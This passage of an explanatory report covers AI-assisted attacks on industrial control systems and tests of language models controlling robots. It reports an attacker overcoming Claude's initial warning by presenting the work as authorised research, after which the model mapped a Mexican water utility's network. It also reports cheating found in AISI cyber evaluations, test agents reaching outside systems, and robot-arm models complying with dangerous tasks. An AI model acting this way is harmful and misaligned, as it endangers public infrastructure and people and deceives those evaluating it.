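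The size of the wider campaign is less certain. Gambit counts nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos counts 11 organisations in addition to the utility. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

### What the attacker decided and what Claude did

The attacker chose to target Mexican public bodies, obtained access to the models and asked for a survey of the utility's network. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the original break-in. Gambit found the attacker had entered several of the victims' networks manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

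Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report saying that Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent but eventually complied. SC Media adds that the attacker presented the work as authorised security research.

Claude identified the gateway, judged its importance and proposed a way in. The attacker, who showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, might have overlooked the server. Claude also carried out much of the work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) reports that across the whole campaign, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led the AI to execute 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That is about 32 prompts per session, so a person was giving directions throughout. Each prompt led to about five commands on average, which the person may not have examined.

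In its blog post, Dragos says that it doesn't currently see attackers using AI that can compromise or disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, instead advertises an AI that "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems". The blog post fits the evidence better, because Claude identified the gateway during a search that a person had ordered, in a network that the attacker had already entered.

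Dragos's main advice is that utilities should monitor their industrial networks. It also sells software for doing this, but that doesn't make the advice wrong. WaterISAC, a body through which water utilities share security information, similarly concludes in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI-enabled attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

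The claim about speed is plausible but rests on judgement, because nobody timed a human intruder in the same network. Dragos says that Claude recognised the gateway within hours of the break-in and that mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer. Ari Ben Am, a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need" specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The Monterrey case can't support that broader claim, because the attacker never got far enough to need much of that knowledge, and finding a gateway to control systems takes less of it than running the plant.

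An ordinary login page stopped the attempt. Anthropic later banned the accounts involved, but no company can ban an attacker who runs an open model on their own servers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models the institute had tested performed about as well in cyber tests as the leading private models of four to seven months earlier.

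### Cooling Tower

AISI has also tested whether models can attack a control system without a person directing each step. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them. The Last Ones simulates a company's office network and takes 32 steps to complete. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and takes seven.

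In April 2026 AISI reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the IT sections of the range. The failure therefore revealed little about how it would handle industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed Cooling Tower, and it too got stuck on the office-network steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

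In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so, and this appears to be the latest result that AISI has published for Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so its success counts call for some caution. It is unclear whether cheating affected the three successful runs.

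The range is also easier to attack than a real utility. The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. No defenders try to remove it, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said in May that it was developing ranges with active defences, but was still listing these gaps in July.

The absence of defenders matters a great deal for how one reads a 30% success rate. An attacker who can try again as often as he likes will almost certainly succeed in the end. After five attempts, the chance of at least one success is already 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting staff, who then shut the attacker out for good. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is

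p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.5, this comes to 46%. With d = 0.9, it falls to 32%, only slightly better than a single attempt. The calculation favors the attacker because it assumes that defenders do nothing to make individual attempts harder.

### A test on real equipment

A more realistic test followed in October 2026. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, built an isolated network in its laboratory in Virginia to stand in for a factory. It contained hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. (Isolation matters here, since in 2026 several agents under test elsewhere reached outside systems.)

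Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight goals. The operators gave them the network boundaries and some general guidance, but no engineering documents. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

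InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report, calls the findings preliminary and says that Booz Allen used two models, which it declined to name. A person had to approve each use of a security weakness and each action with a physical effect, so the arm moved on a model's command only after a person had approved it. This requirement was a safety measure that an attacker could leave out.

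Firewalls and network separation slowed or blocked the models, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start on one run. But the models often found another route. Neither account mentions a team of defenders or gives the number of attempts behind each goal, so one can't compare the eight successes with AISI's 3 out of 10.

Booz Allen found that the models could work with real controllers, and one of them mapped the arm's protective zones and limits of movement before moving it. This still weakens one reassuring reading of Monterrey, that a model may recognise industrial equipment but won't know what to do with it. But the movement was small and controlled, and nobody had asked the models to damage anything.

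### Why access is not yet damage

If Claude had got past the login page in Monterrey, the attacker might have been able to see readings from the plant, and perhaps to send commands. He would still have had to work out what the equipment did. A controller may store a tank's level as the number 713, with no label to show whether it means centimetres, a percentage with the decimal point left out, or a pump's speed. An outsider also has to infer from drawings, manuals and readings what the utility's engineers already know, such as which pump feeds which district and what happens if it stops.

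The plant's own protections include interlocks, which are devices or rules that prevent an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock can keep a pump from starting while the valve in front of it is closed. Engineers install interlocks because operators make mistakes and sensors fail, but interlocks can also block a harmful command from an intruder. They are less help if they run on a controller that the intruder can reprogram, so it is valuable to have some that work without the network.

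Time also helps the utility. Say the tank on the hill holds 4,000 cubic metres and supplies 20,000 people, who each use a quarter of a cubic metre a day. If the pump stops, the tank runs dry after

4,000 m³ ÷ (20,000 × 0.25 m³ per day) = 0.8 days

or about 19 hours. An employee can drive to the pump, switch it to local control and start it by hand. This works only if someone notices. Booz Allen found that one compromised system could both send commands to controllers and falsify the operators' screens, in which case the first sign of trouble might be a phone call from a customer with no water. It also gets harder if fifty pumps stop on the same night and the utility has ten people to send out.

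Attackers have overcome these obstacles without AI. In December 2015, after months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity distributors, intruders opened circuit breakers and cut power to more than 200,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, largely by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

Models could shorten the months of preparation. Frenos, another industrial security company, tested ten models' attack planning on supplied descriptions of industrial systems and in simulations. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans about 90% of the time. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish summary of an Axios report, puts their rate of complete success at 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos found that models sometimes left out essential steps or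 assumed access they didn't have, and either mistake could end an attack on a real plant.

An intruder's mistakes can also do harm, because industrial systems tolerate unexpected traffic poorly. Yeniçağ notes that even a failed attack can halt operations. An intruder must understand the process to produce a particular effect, but can cause some disruption with much less knowledge. Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at water utilities in the United States and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

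The five US agencies report that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. They think the attackers are probably still exploring and preparing for later disruption. Their advice includes installing security updates, strengthening access controls and making sure no controller can be reached from the internet. These measures aren't specific to AI, and neither was the login page in Monterrey.

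## General-purpose models given control of a robot

The models in Booz Allen's test had to break into a network before they could move the robot arm. Other researchers have connected a model directly to a robot to see what the model could do. They mostly used general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which were not designed to control a robot.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees spent a day in a warehouse trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that none of them had much experience with robots. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude.

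Both teams started with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write a program that would find the ball and bring it back to a patch of artificial grass with nobody steering. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to bring the ball back by itself.

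Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the online advice about them is wrong. That advice led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest method, and the organisers eventually gave the team a hint. Once connected, this team wrote its steering program faster than the team with Claude.

The team with Claude also made the most dangerous mistake of the day. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

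Before the event, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. It got stuck connecting to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported a new attempt in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 did the rest in each of three trials, except for the tasks that required a person to operate a controller.

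| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without. Both teams were beginners, so the ratios don't show how Opus 4.7 compares with a robotics engineer, who would presumably have connected to the robot much sooner. The comparison with Opus 4.1 is more informative, because that model was Anthropic's best less than a year earlier and had failed at the first step. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general improvements in the models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make them better at robotics.

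### Why the ball did not come home

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and lined it up with the patch of grass, but controlled the pushes poorly. People using handheld controllers had managed this after some practice, by nudging the ball gently and watching where it went.

A little geometry shows why watching matters so much. Suppose the ball has a radius of 20 centimetres and the robot's nose hits it 3.5 centimetres to one side of the centre. Ignoring friction, the ball rolls off course by

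arcsin(3.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 10°

If the grass is 5 metres away, a single long push that is 10° off misses its centre by 5 × tan 10°, or about 90 centimetres. If the robot instead gives five nudges of about a metre each and aims again before every one, each nudge is still 10° off, but the next one corrects for it. Only the error of the last nudge remains, which is about 18 centimetres. This second method is a closed loop, and it works even with bad aim. The program must detect where the ball has gone, relate the error to the last push and adjust the next one. Ilie and colleagues describe this as something people do very well and Claude struggled with.

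Connecting to a camera also involves trial and error, but a failed attempt returns an error message that the model can read. When a push goes wrong, the program gets no such message and has to measure from pictures how far the ball is from where it should be. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, which shows that the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models could write such a program with more time and better supporting software.

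### Writing a program and moving the joints

The robot came with software that turns a command such as "forward" into coordinated movements of its twelve joints, so Opus 4.7 didn't have to work out how to make it walk. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model has to do more of this work itself. The researchers gave several models control of simulated robots in different ways. In the most direct, the model set the force of each motor at every step of the simulation. In others, it wrote a program to do this, trained a controller by trial and error, or sent simple commands to a controller that somebody else had trained.

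Direct control of a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands per second. The models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is too slow to stop an unbalanced robot from falling. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the model was calculating, so their results for direct control are an upper limit on real-time performance. Even with these pauses, Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated robot dog upright but couldn't make it stand up from a collapsed position.

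Writing a program avoids the delay, because the model can take as long as it needs in advance and the finished program runs at the robot's speed. Programs written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview balanced the dog for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. A humanoid with 29 joints was much harder, and no model got it to stand up.

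A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so it can wait for a slow model. Berman and colleagues let general-purpose models specify each movement of a simulated arm's hand, using camera images and force sensor readings. The best, Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. MolmoAct, a specialised model trained to output movements, achieved 86%, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Every general model did far better when it could accept or change movements proposed by MolmoAct, but still did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the general models rejected good proposals. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

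Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could mark a point on the camera image and get the identity and distance of the object there.

Tests on a real robot dog showed the same weakness. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, had to find a table marked with a blue X. It sent the robot charging at the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin but misjudged it as out of the way, and the robot dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors. These were single runs rather than measured trials, but Berman and colleagues say they generally agreed with the simulations.

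A model can also improve a robot's controller by repeatedly testing it on real machines. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes a project called ENPIRE, which used agents running on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. A Russian report, Rambler's *Роботы Nvidia научились сами устанавливать видеокарты в материнские платы*, attributes the project to Nvidia. It says that eight agents received a fleet of robots and one instruction, to solve the task as fast as possible and without mistakes. One robot learned to push a graphics card into its slot. After each attempt, the software checks the result and resets the task without human help. The agents don't need to answer quickly, because they change the controller between attempts.

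### Butter-Bench: planning without arms

In October 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, published *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test that left out the difficult movements. Models controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera, a lidar and a tray. The robot's built-in software mapped the office, avoided obstacles and drove to a given point. The model chose an action, such as driving, turning or taking a photograph, then received new pictures and chose again. People had to put the butter on the tray and take it off.

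The robot had six tasks. It had to find packages near the exit, use clues such as a snowflake symbol to work out which one contained butter, and notice that the person who had asked for the butter was no longer at their desk. It also had to wait until the recipient confirmed taking the butter, and plan a route in steps of at most four metres. The sixth task was a complete delivery within 15 minutes. Each model had five attempts at each task. Three people did the same tasks by operating the robot through a web page, with the same tools and without knowing the layout of the office.

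Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models, succeeding in 12 of its 30 attempts (40%), while the people averaged 95%. No model detected that the person had left the desk, and Grok 4 headed for its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of its five route-planning attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models tended to aim the robot straight through walls, and it sometimes drifted around the corner after enough failed attempts.

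Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained further to reason about objects, space and a robot's actions (embodied reasoning). It scored 27%, and they conclude that the extra training did not help. The evidence for that is weak, because only four successful attempts separate it from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google has not said whether it built the robotics model on 2.5 Pro or the smaller 2.5 Flash. If it used Flash, the training may have helped a weaker model. The robotics model also lost three of its five complete deliveries by asking too many questions. Google has since released version 1.6, which TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming* describes as a major improvement in spatial reasoning.

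All the models in Butter-Bench are now outdated. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a newer test, released in November 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine got full marks for moving around a warehouse without disturbing the packages.

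But none of them got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers. These results agree with a roboticist's remark in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that ordering the steps for making tea is the easy part. The results can't show whether newer models would wait for someone to take the butter, because they come from a simulation with different tasks.

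### Astra paints a bridge

The Economist reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Astra, when connected to a robot arm, can "teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge". The article, which the Hindustan Times republished, gives no source for this. The claim goes back to a post on X by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. Understanding Robots reports that Simonian posted it in the week after Astra's release on 3 September, that he had given the model an arm, some brushes and a picture of the bridge, and that the painting was astonishingly good after five iterations. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that the arm costs about $150 and that Astra planned where to begin, then used a camera to monitor the painting's progress.

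"Teach itself" overstates what Astra did. Simonian chose the subject, assembled the equipment and ran the five iterations, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changes he made. Astra's weights presumably stayed the same throughout. One successful painting, posted by an employee of the company that sells the model, also does not show how often the method fails. Still, Astra chose brush strokes and checked them with the camera rather than replaying a recorded path. This closed loop suits a slow model because a half-finished painting stays the same while the model calculates.

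The start-up Robocurve, which tests AI models on real robots, has more systematic results. Its co-founder told Understanding Robots that Astra succeeded in 95% of attempts to put a block into a bowl, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had managed 5%. Huxiu gives Astra's result as 19 of 20 attempts. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 75% to nearly 100% for the block and from about 1% to 32% for the puzzle piece, so the gap between the two tasks is too large to be chance. The puzzle piece has to be placed much more precisely than the block, which can land anywhere in the bowl.

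Understanding Robots writes that Astra controls robots directly, but this means it specifies positions for the gripper. Ordinary software then calculates the joint angles, a process called inverse kinematics. For a simple arm with two segments of lengths a and b, reaching a point at distance d from the shoulder, the angle at the elbow follows from

cos(elbow) = (a² + b² − d²) ÷ (2ab)

If both segments of the arm are 12 centimetres long and the point is 18 centimetres away, the elbow has to bend to about 97°. The arm's own electronics then move the motors to the calculated angles. When somebody had Astra control a walking robot at 50 commands per second, the attempt lasted only five seconds because inference was too slow.

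Changing the software between Astra and the robot arms can make a large difference to how well it controls them. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real arms. At first, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average cost of $164.34 for running the model. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another answer. Laurente-Ticong reports that with these tools Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and an average cost of $12.72, though a person could do the task in a few seconds. The model was the same in both tests, so a failure with one set of tools doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

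Roboticists disagree about where this will lead. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both a robot's reasoning and its movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes.

A robot arm can't refuse an instruction the way a shop employee can. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) describes a safety test in which leading models controlling a robot arm chose to carry out dangerous physical tasks up to 97% of the time. If the model doesn't refuse, only a software limit or someone standing nearby can prevent the movement.

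### Does intelligence need a body?

Philosophers and scientists disagreed about how important a body is to intelligence long before anyone connected a language model to a robot. According to the embodiment hypothesis, intelligence depends on having a body that senses the world and acts in it.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will find unknown signs defined by other unknown signs, and will never learn what any of them means. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must be connected to things through the senses. On this view, a model trained only on text is in the same position as the person with the dictionary.

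The roboticist Rodney Brooks inferred that movement and perception are harder to develop than language and abstract reasoning, because they took far longer to evolve. He concluded that researchers should build machines that deal with the real world from the start.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in 1991 that perception depends on action. They discussed an experiment with pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. In the light, one kitten in each pair walked around and pulled the other in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked developed normal vision, but the others bumped into objects and failed to notice edges.

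The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. He argued that good reasoning relies on bodily feelings, which mark some options as good and others as bad, and that these feelings originate in the body's need to keep itself alive. A low battery doesn't give a hosted model this kind of need, since the weights are stored somewhere else. (When a charging dock malfunctioned during early work on Butter-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did write pages of mock-desperate text, including a musical about docking, but the researchers couldn't reproduce this with newer models.)

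Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept Harnad's grounding problem but argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. They define grounding as how symbols get consistent meanings from something outside themselves, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They draw on five established definitions of intelligence to derive four abilities that they consider sufficient for it: having goals, predicting what will happen, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience.

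Ma and Narayanan then ask what each ability requires. Prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistical patterns. Having a goal and learning from experience both need grounding, because they require some way of ranking states of the world as better or worse. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes. But a digital environment that follows consistent rules can provide all of this. For example, they imagine an agent that earns money on the internet by selling software and data processing, compares the returns and concentrates on whatever pays best.

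Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can learn the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, support the part of the argument about cause and effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and that it worked out the mechanics and wrote them down as logical rules. Astra did this without a body, but the environments are far simpler than a kitchen and their rules much more consistent.

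The weakest part of the argument is its definition of intelligence. If having a goal only means ranking some states above others, then a chess program has goals and a body is unnecessary. Damasio would say this leaves out why anything matters to a living creature. The imagined agent also relies on a human helper to transfer money and get past the checks websites use to block software. Ma and Narayanan require all the ideas to come from the agent, but the helper still supplies some of what a body would provide.

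They do expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a sufficiently rich digital environment is hard to build. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, though they deny that intelligence requires it.

Astra's success with the block is evidence against a strong version of this second concession. OpenAI did not design Astra for the physical world, yet it learned enough about space and objects to put a block into a bowl almost every time. Astra did learn from text and pictures made by people with bodies, as Brooks or Varela could reply, but this means that a learner can get some physical knowledge second-hand.

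The failure with the puzzle piece could have more ordinary explanations than the model never having handled anything, such as an imprecise arm, poor camera views or too few corrections per minute. Missing force sensors are a less convincing explanation, because the roboticist in Scientific American found that the company Physical Intelligence trains robots to insert keys using cameras alone. The failures in Butter-Bench and Project Fetch are equally ambiguous. Newer models have become much better at controlling robots without having first learned through a body, so an earlier model's failure doesn't show that such learning is necessary.

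None of these experiments was meant to test the embodiment hypothesis. A better test could follow the design of the kitten experiment. Researchers could take two copies of the same model and let one practise with a robot arm, while the other received recordings of everything the first saw and did. Both would then use the same arm to attempt the same puzzle. If only the first copy had improved, it would have learned something by acting that the second could not learn from recordings. That result would apply only to physical skill, and supporters of the embodiment hypothesis would still have to show that intelligence in general depends on it.

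## Robots and cars that carry their own models

Astra could work slowly on a painting, but a robot walking around a living room has to react much faster, so several companies run the model on the robot itself. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, also uses onboard computers to drive its cars. This makes a robot or car less dependent on a data centre, but Waymo's cars still stopped in the streets when the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025.

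### From camera images to joint angles

Suppose somebody tells a humanoid robot to put a toy car in a basket. Its vision-language-action (VLA) model receives the latest camera pictures, the instruction and the current angle of each joint. One part of the model cuts every picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. The words of the instruction are converted similarly. The language part of the model then processes the pictures and words together, so the squares showing the toy car affect the result more than those showing a sofa.

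The last part of the model turns the result into movements. Two arms with seven joints each and two grippers need 16 numbers for each instant, so a chunk of 50 instants contains 800 numbers. π0 starts from random numbers and adjusts them all together over a few passes. VLA-0 instead generates its movements as ordinary digits, one token after another, which probably explains most of its 6.3-second delay on Thor.

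To train such a model, people usually steer a robot by remote control while a computer records what the cameras saw and how the joints moved. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce an error, which in its simplest form is

error = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

The model learns what a person did next in a similar scene. The error doesn't measure whether the toy ended up in the basket, so developers have to test that separately.

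Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, divides this work between two networks in its model Helix. According to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, System 2 has about 7 billion parameters and interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, while System 1 has 80 million parameters. System 2 passes a summary, again a list of numbers, to System 1, which turns it into movement commands 200 times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*.

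System 1 therefore sends about 25 commands for every update from System 2. If someone moves the toy car, System 1 can adjust the hand before System 2 sends its next update. An arm that carries out a long chunk of movements without new pictures can't make that adjustment.

The split also saves memory bandwidth. At one byte per parameter, running System 2 eight times a second means reading 56 gigabytes per second, and System 1 adds 16. Running the large network 200 times a second would take 1,400 gigabytes per second, about five times what Thor can deliver.

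The first Helix controlled only the upper body. Its successor, Helix 02, also controls the legs and has a third network, System 0, for stable and natural motion. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. System 0 only has to keep the robot steady while the other two networks direct the reach, so it doesn't need to recognise a toy car.

### What stays in the data centre

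The Robot Report, a trade publication, says that Figure's Helix model runs entirely on chips inside the robot. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that Helix can work without a cloud connection and that Figure sends new software to its robots every week. If a home's internet connection fails, a robot running Helix can keep folding a towel, but it can't receive updates until the connection is restored.

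Figure still needs data centres to produce the weights. It trains newer versions on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says more than 86,000 people a week contribute through a phone app and wearable cameras, and that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, 2,100 people are filming at any moment, and the collection gains about 353,000 hours a week, or four hours per contributor. The reported numbers come from Figure, but they are at least consistent with each other. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report from 华尔街见闻, says Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training Helix.

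Most of Google's Gemini Robotics model runs in a data centre, and a small part on the robot turns its output into movements. Google reported in 2025 that getting from camera image to movement took about a quarter of a second. In June of that year it released Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs entirely on the robot and works without a network. Google said that developers could adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. It continued to offer the larger model to developers who wanted the best results and could rely on a connection.

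### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

When Figure presented Helix 2.5 on 17 September, its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the Bay Area for a trial. The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed. Figure designed, ran and scored the trial itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had independently reviewed the results.

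Only the homes and objects were new to the robots in the trial, which Figure calls zero-shot. The company had already trained the model for each of the three tasks with data from other places. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that Figure set aside the test objects beforehand, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none appeared in the task data. The robots worked with the sofas, beds and tables already in each home.

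Figure used a separate version of the model for each of the three chores and did not change these versions between homes. Trials received no credit for partial success. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and a folded towel's corners had to meet to within an inch. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

To find out how much Index helped, Figure trained a second set of models with the same design and the same task data, but without Index. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary, copies the counts from Figure's chart:

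| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without Index as 9%, though 35 of 420 is 8.3%. The discrepancy is small compared with the 48-percentage-point improvement with Index. Each task had only four or five trials per home, and trials in the same home tend to succeed or fail together, so the 56% is less precise than it would be with 420 independent trials. But the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

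The toy task looks harder than it is because one missed toy spoils the whole trial. If the robot succeeds with each of 14 toys with the same probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁴. A 40% success rate then implies

p = 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

Without Index, p is about 0.81, so Index reduced failures per toy from roughly 19% to 6%. This threefold improvement appears as eightfold in the table. To tidy the room in 95% of trials, the robot would need to succeed with 99.6% of the toys. These numbers are rough because a robot that gets stuck behind a sofa misses all the remaining toys.

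凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which a robot missed the last toy and tried again from another angle, which shows that it was responding to what its cameras saw. A person had handed it the basket. In another video, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. At that speed, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so Figure's roughly four hours of published video can't include every success.

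Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 matched an earlier Helix 02 model with half as much task data, even though Figure had collected the older model's data in the same place it tested that model. Infobae also reports that none of the tested tasks makes up more than 1.9% of Index. At 1.9%, a single week's new video would still include about 6,700 hours of people doing one chore.

Figure also tested whether more video would help. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest model using eight times as much data as the smallest. It used the smaller models to predict the largest model's error before training it, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change in error. Like the error in the formula above, this one measures how accurately a model predicts movements. A steady fall in it is a good sign, but it can't be used to work out how much video the robot would need to tidy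 a room reliably.

### What the robots cost and where they work

Homes are still a small market for humanoid robots. Figure 03, the robot in the September trial, costs companies $89,000, with a minimum order of ten, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. The price includes a year's subscription to Figure's cloud platform. NOWnews also reports that Figure plans to lease robots to households for about $600 a month and eventually sell them for less than $20,000, but has not set a date. These prices have not been firmly confirmed.

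Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the rival company 1X is already taking orders for its home robot, NEO. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X plans to make the first American deliveries in 2026. NEO comes with basic abilities, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar tasks. During those sessions, the household relies on a working connection and on the expert, who may also see inside the home.

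Factories have more experience with humanoids. BMW used an earlier model, Figure 02, for ten months in 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, to pick up sheet-metal parts and position them for welding. According to BMW figures reported by Market Business News, the robot handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. Although the robot had its own computers, BMW still had to install extra safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage.

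Five million industrial robots were working worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of them are not humanoids and do not run VLA models. A welding arm that repeats a programmed path works well when the parts always arrive in the same position, and it doesn't need to interpret instructions.

### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

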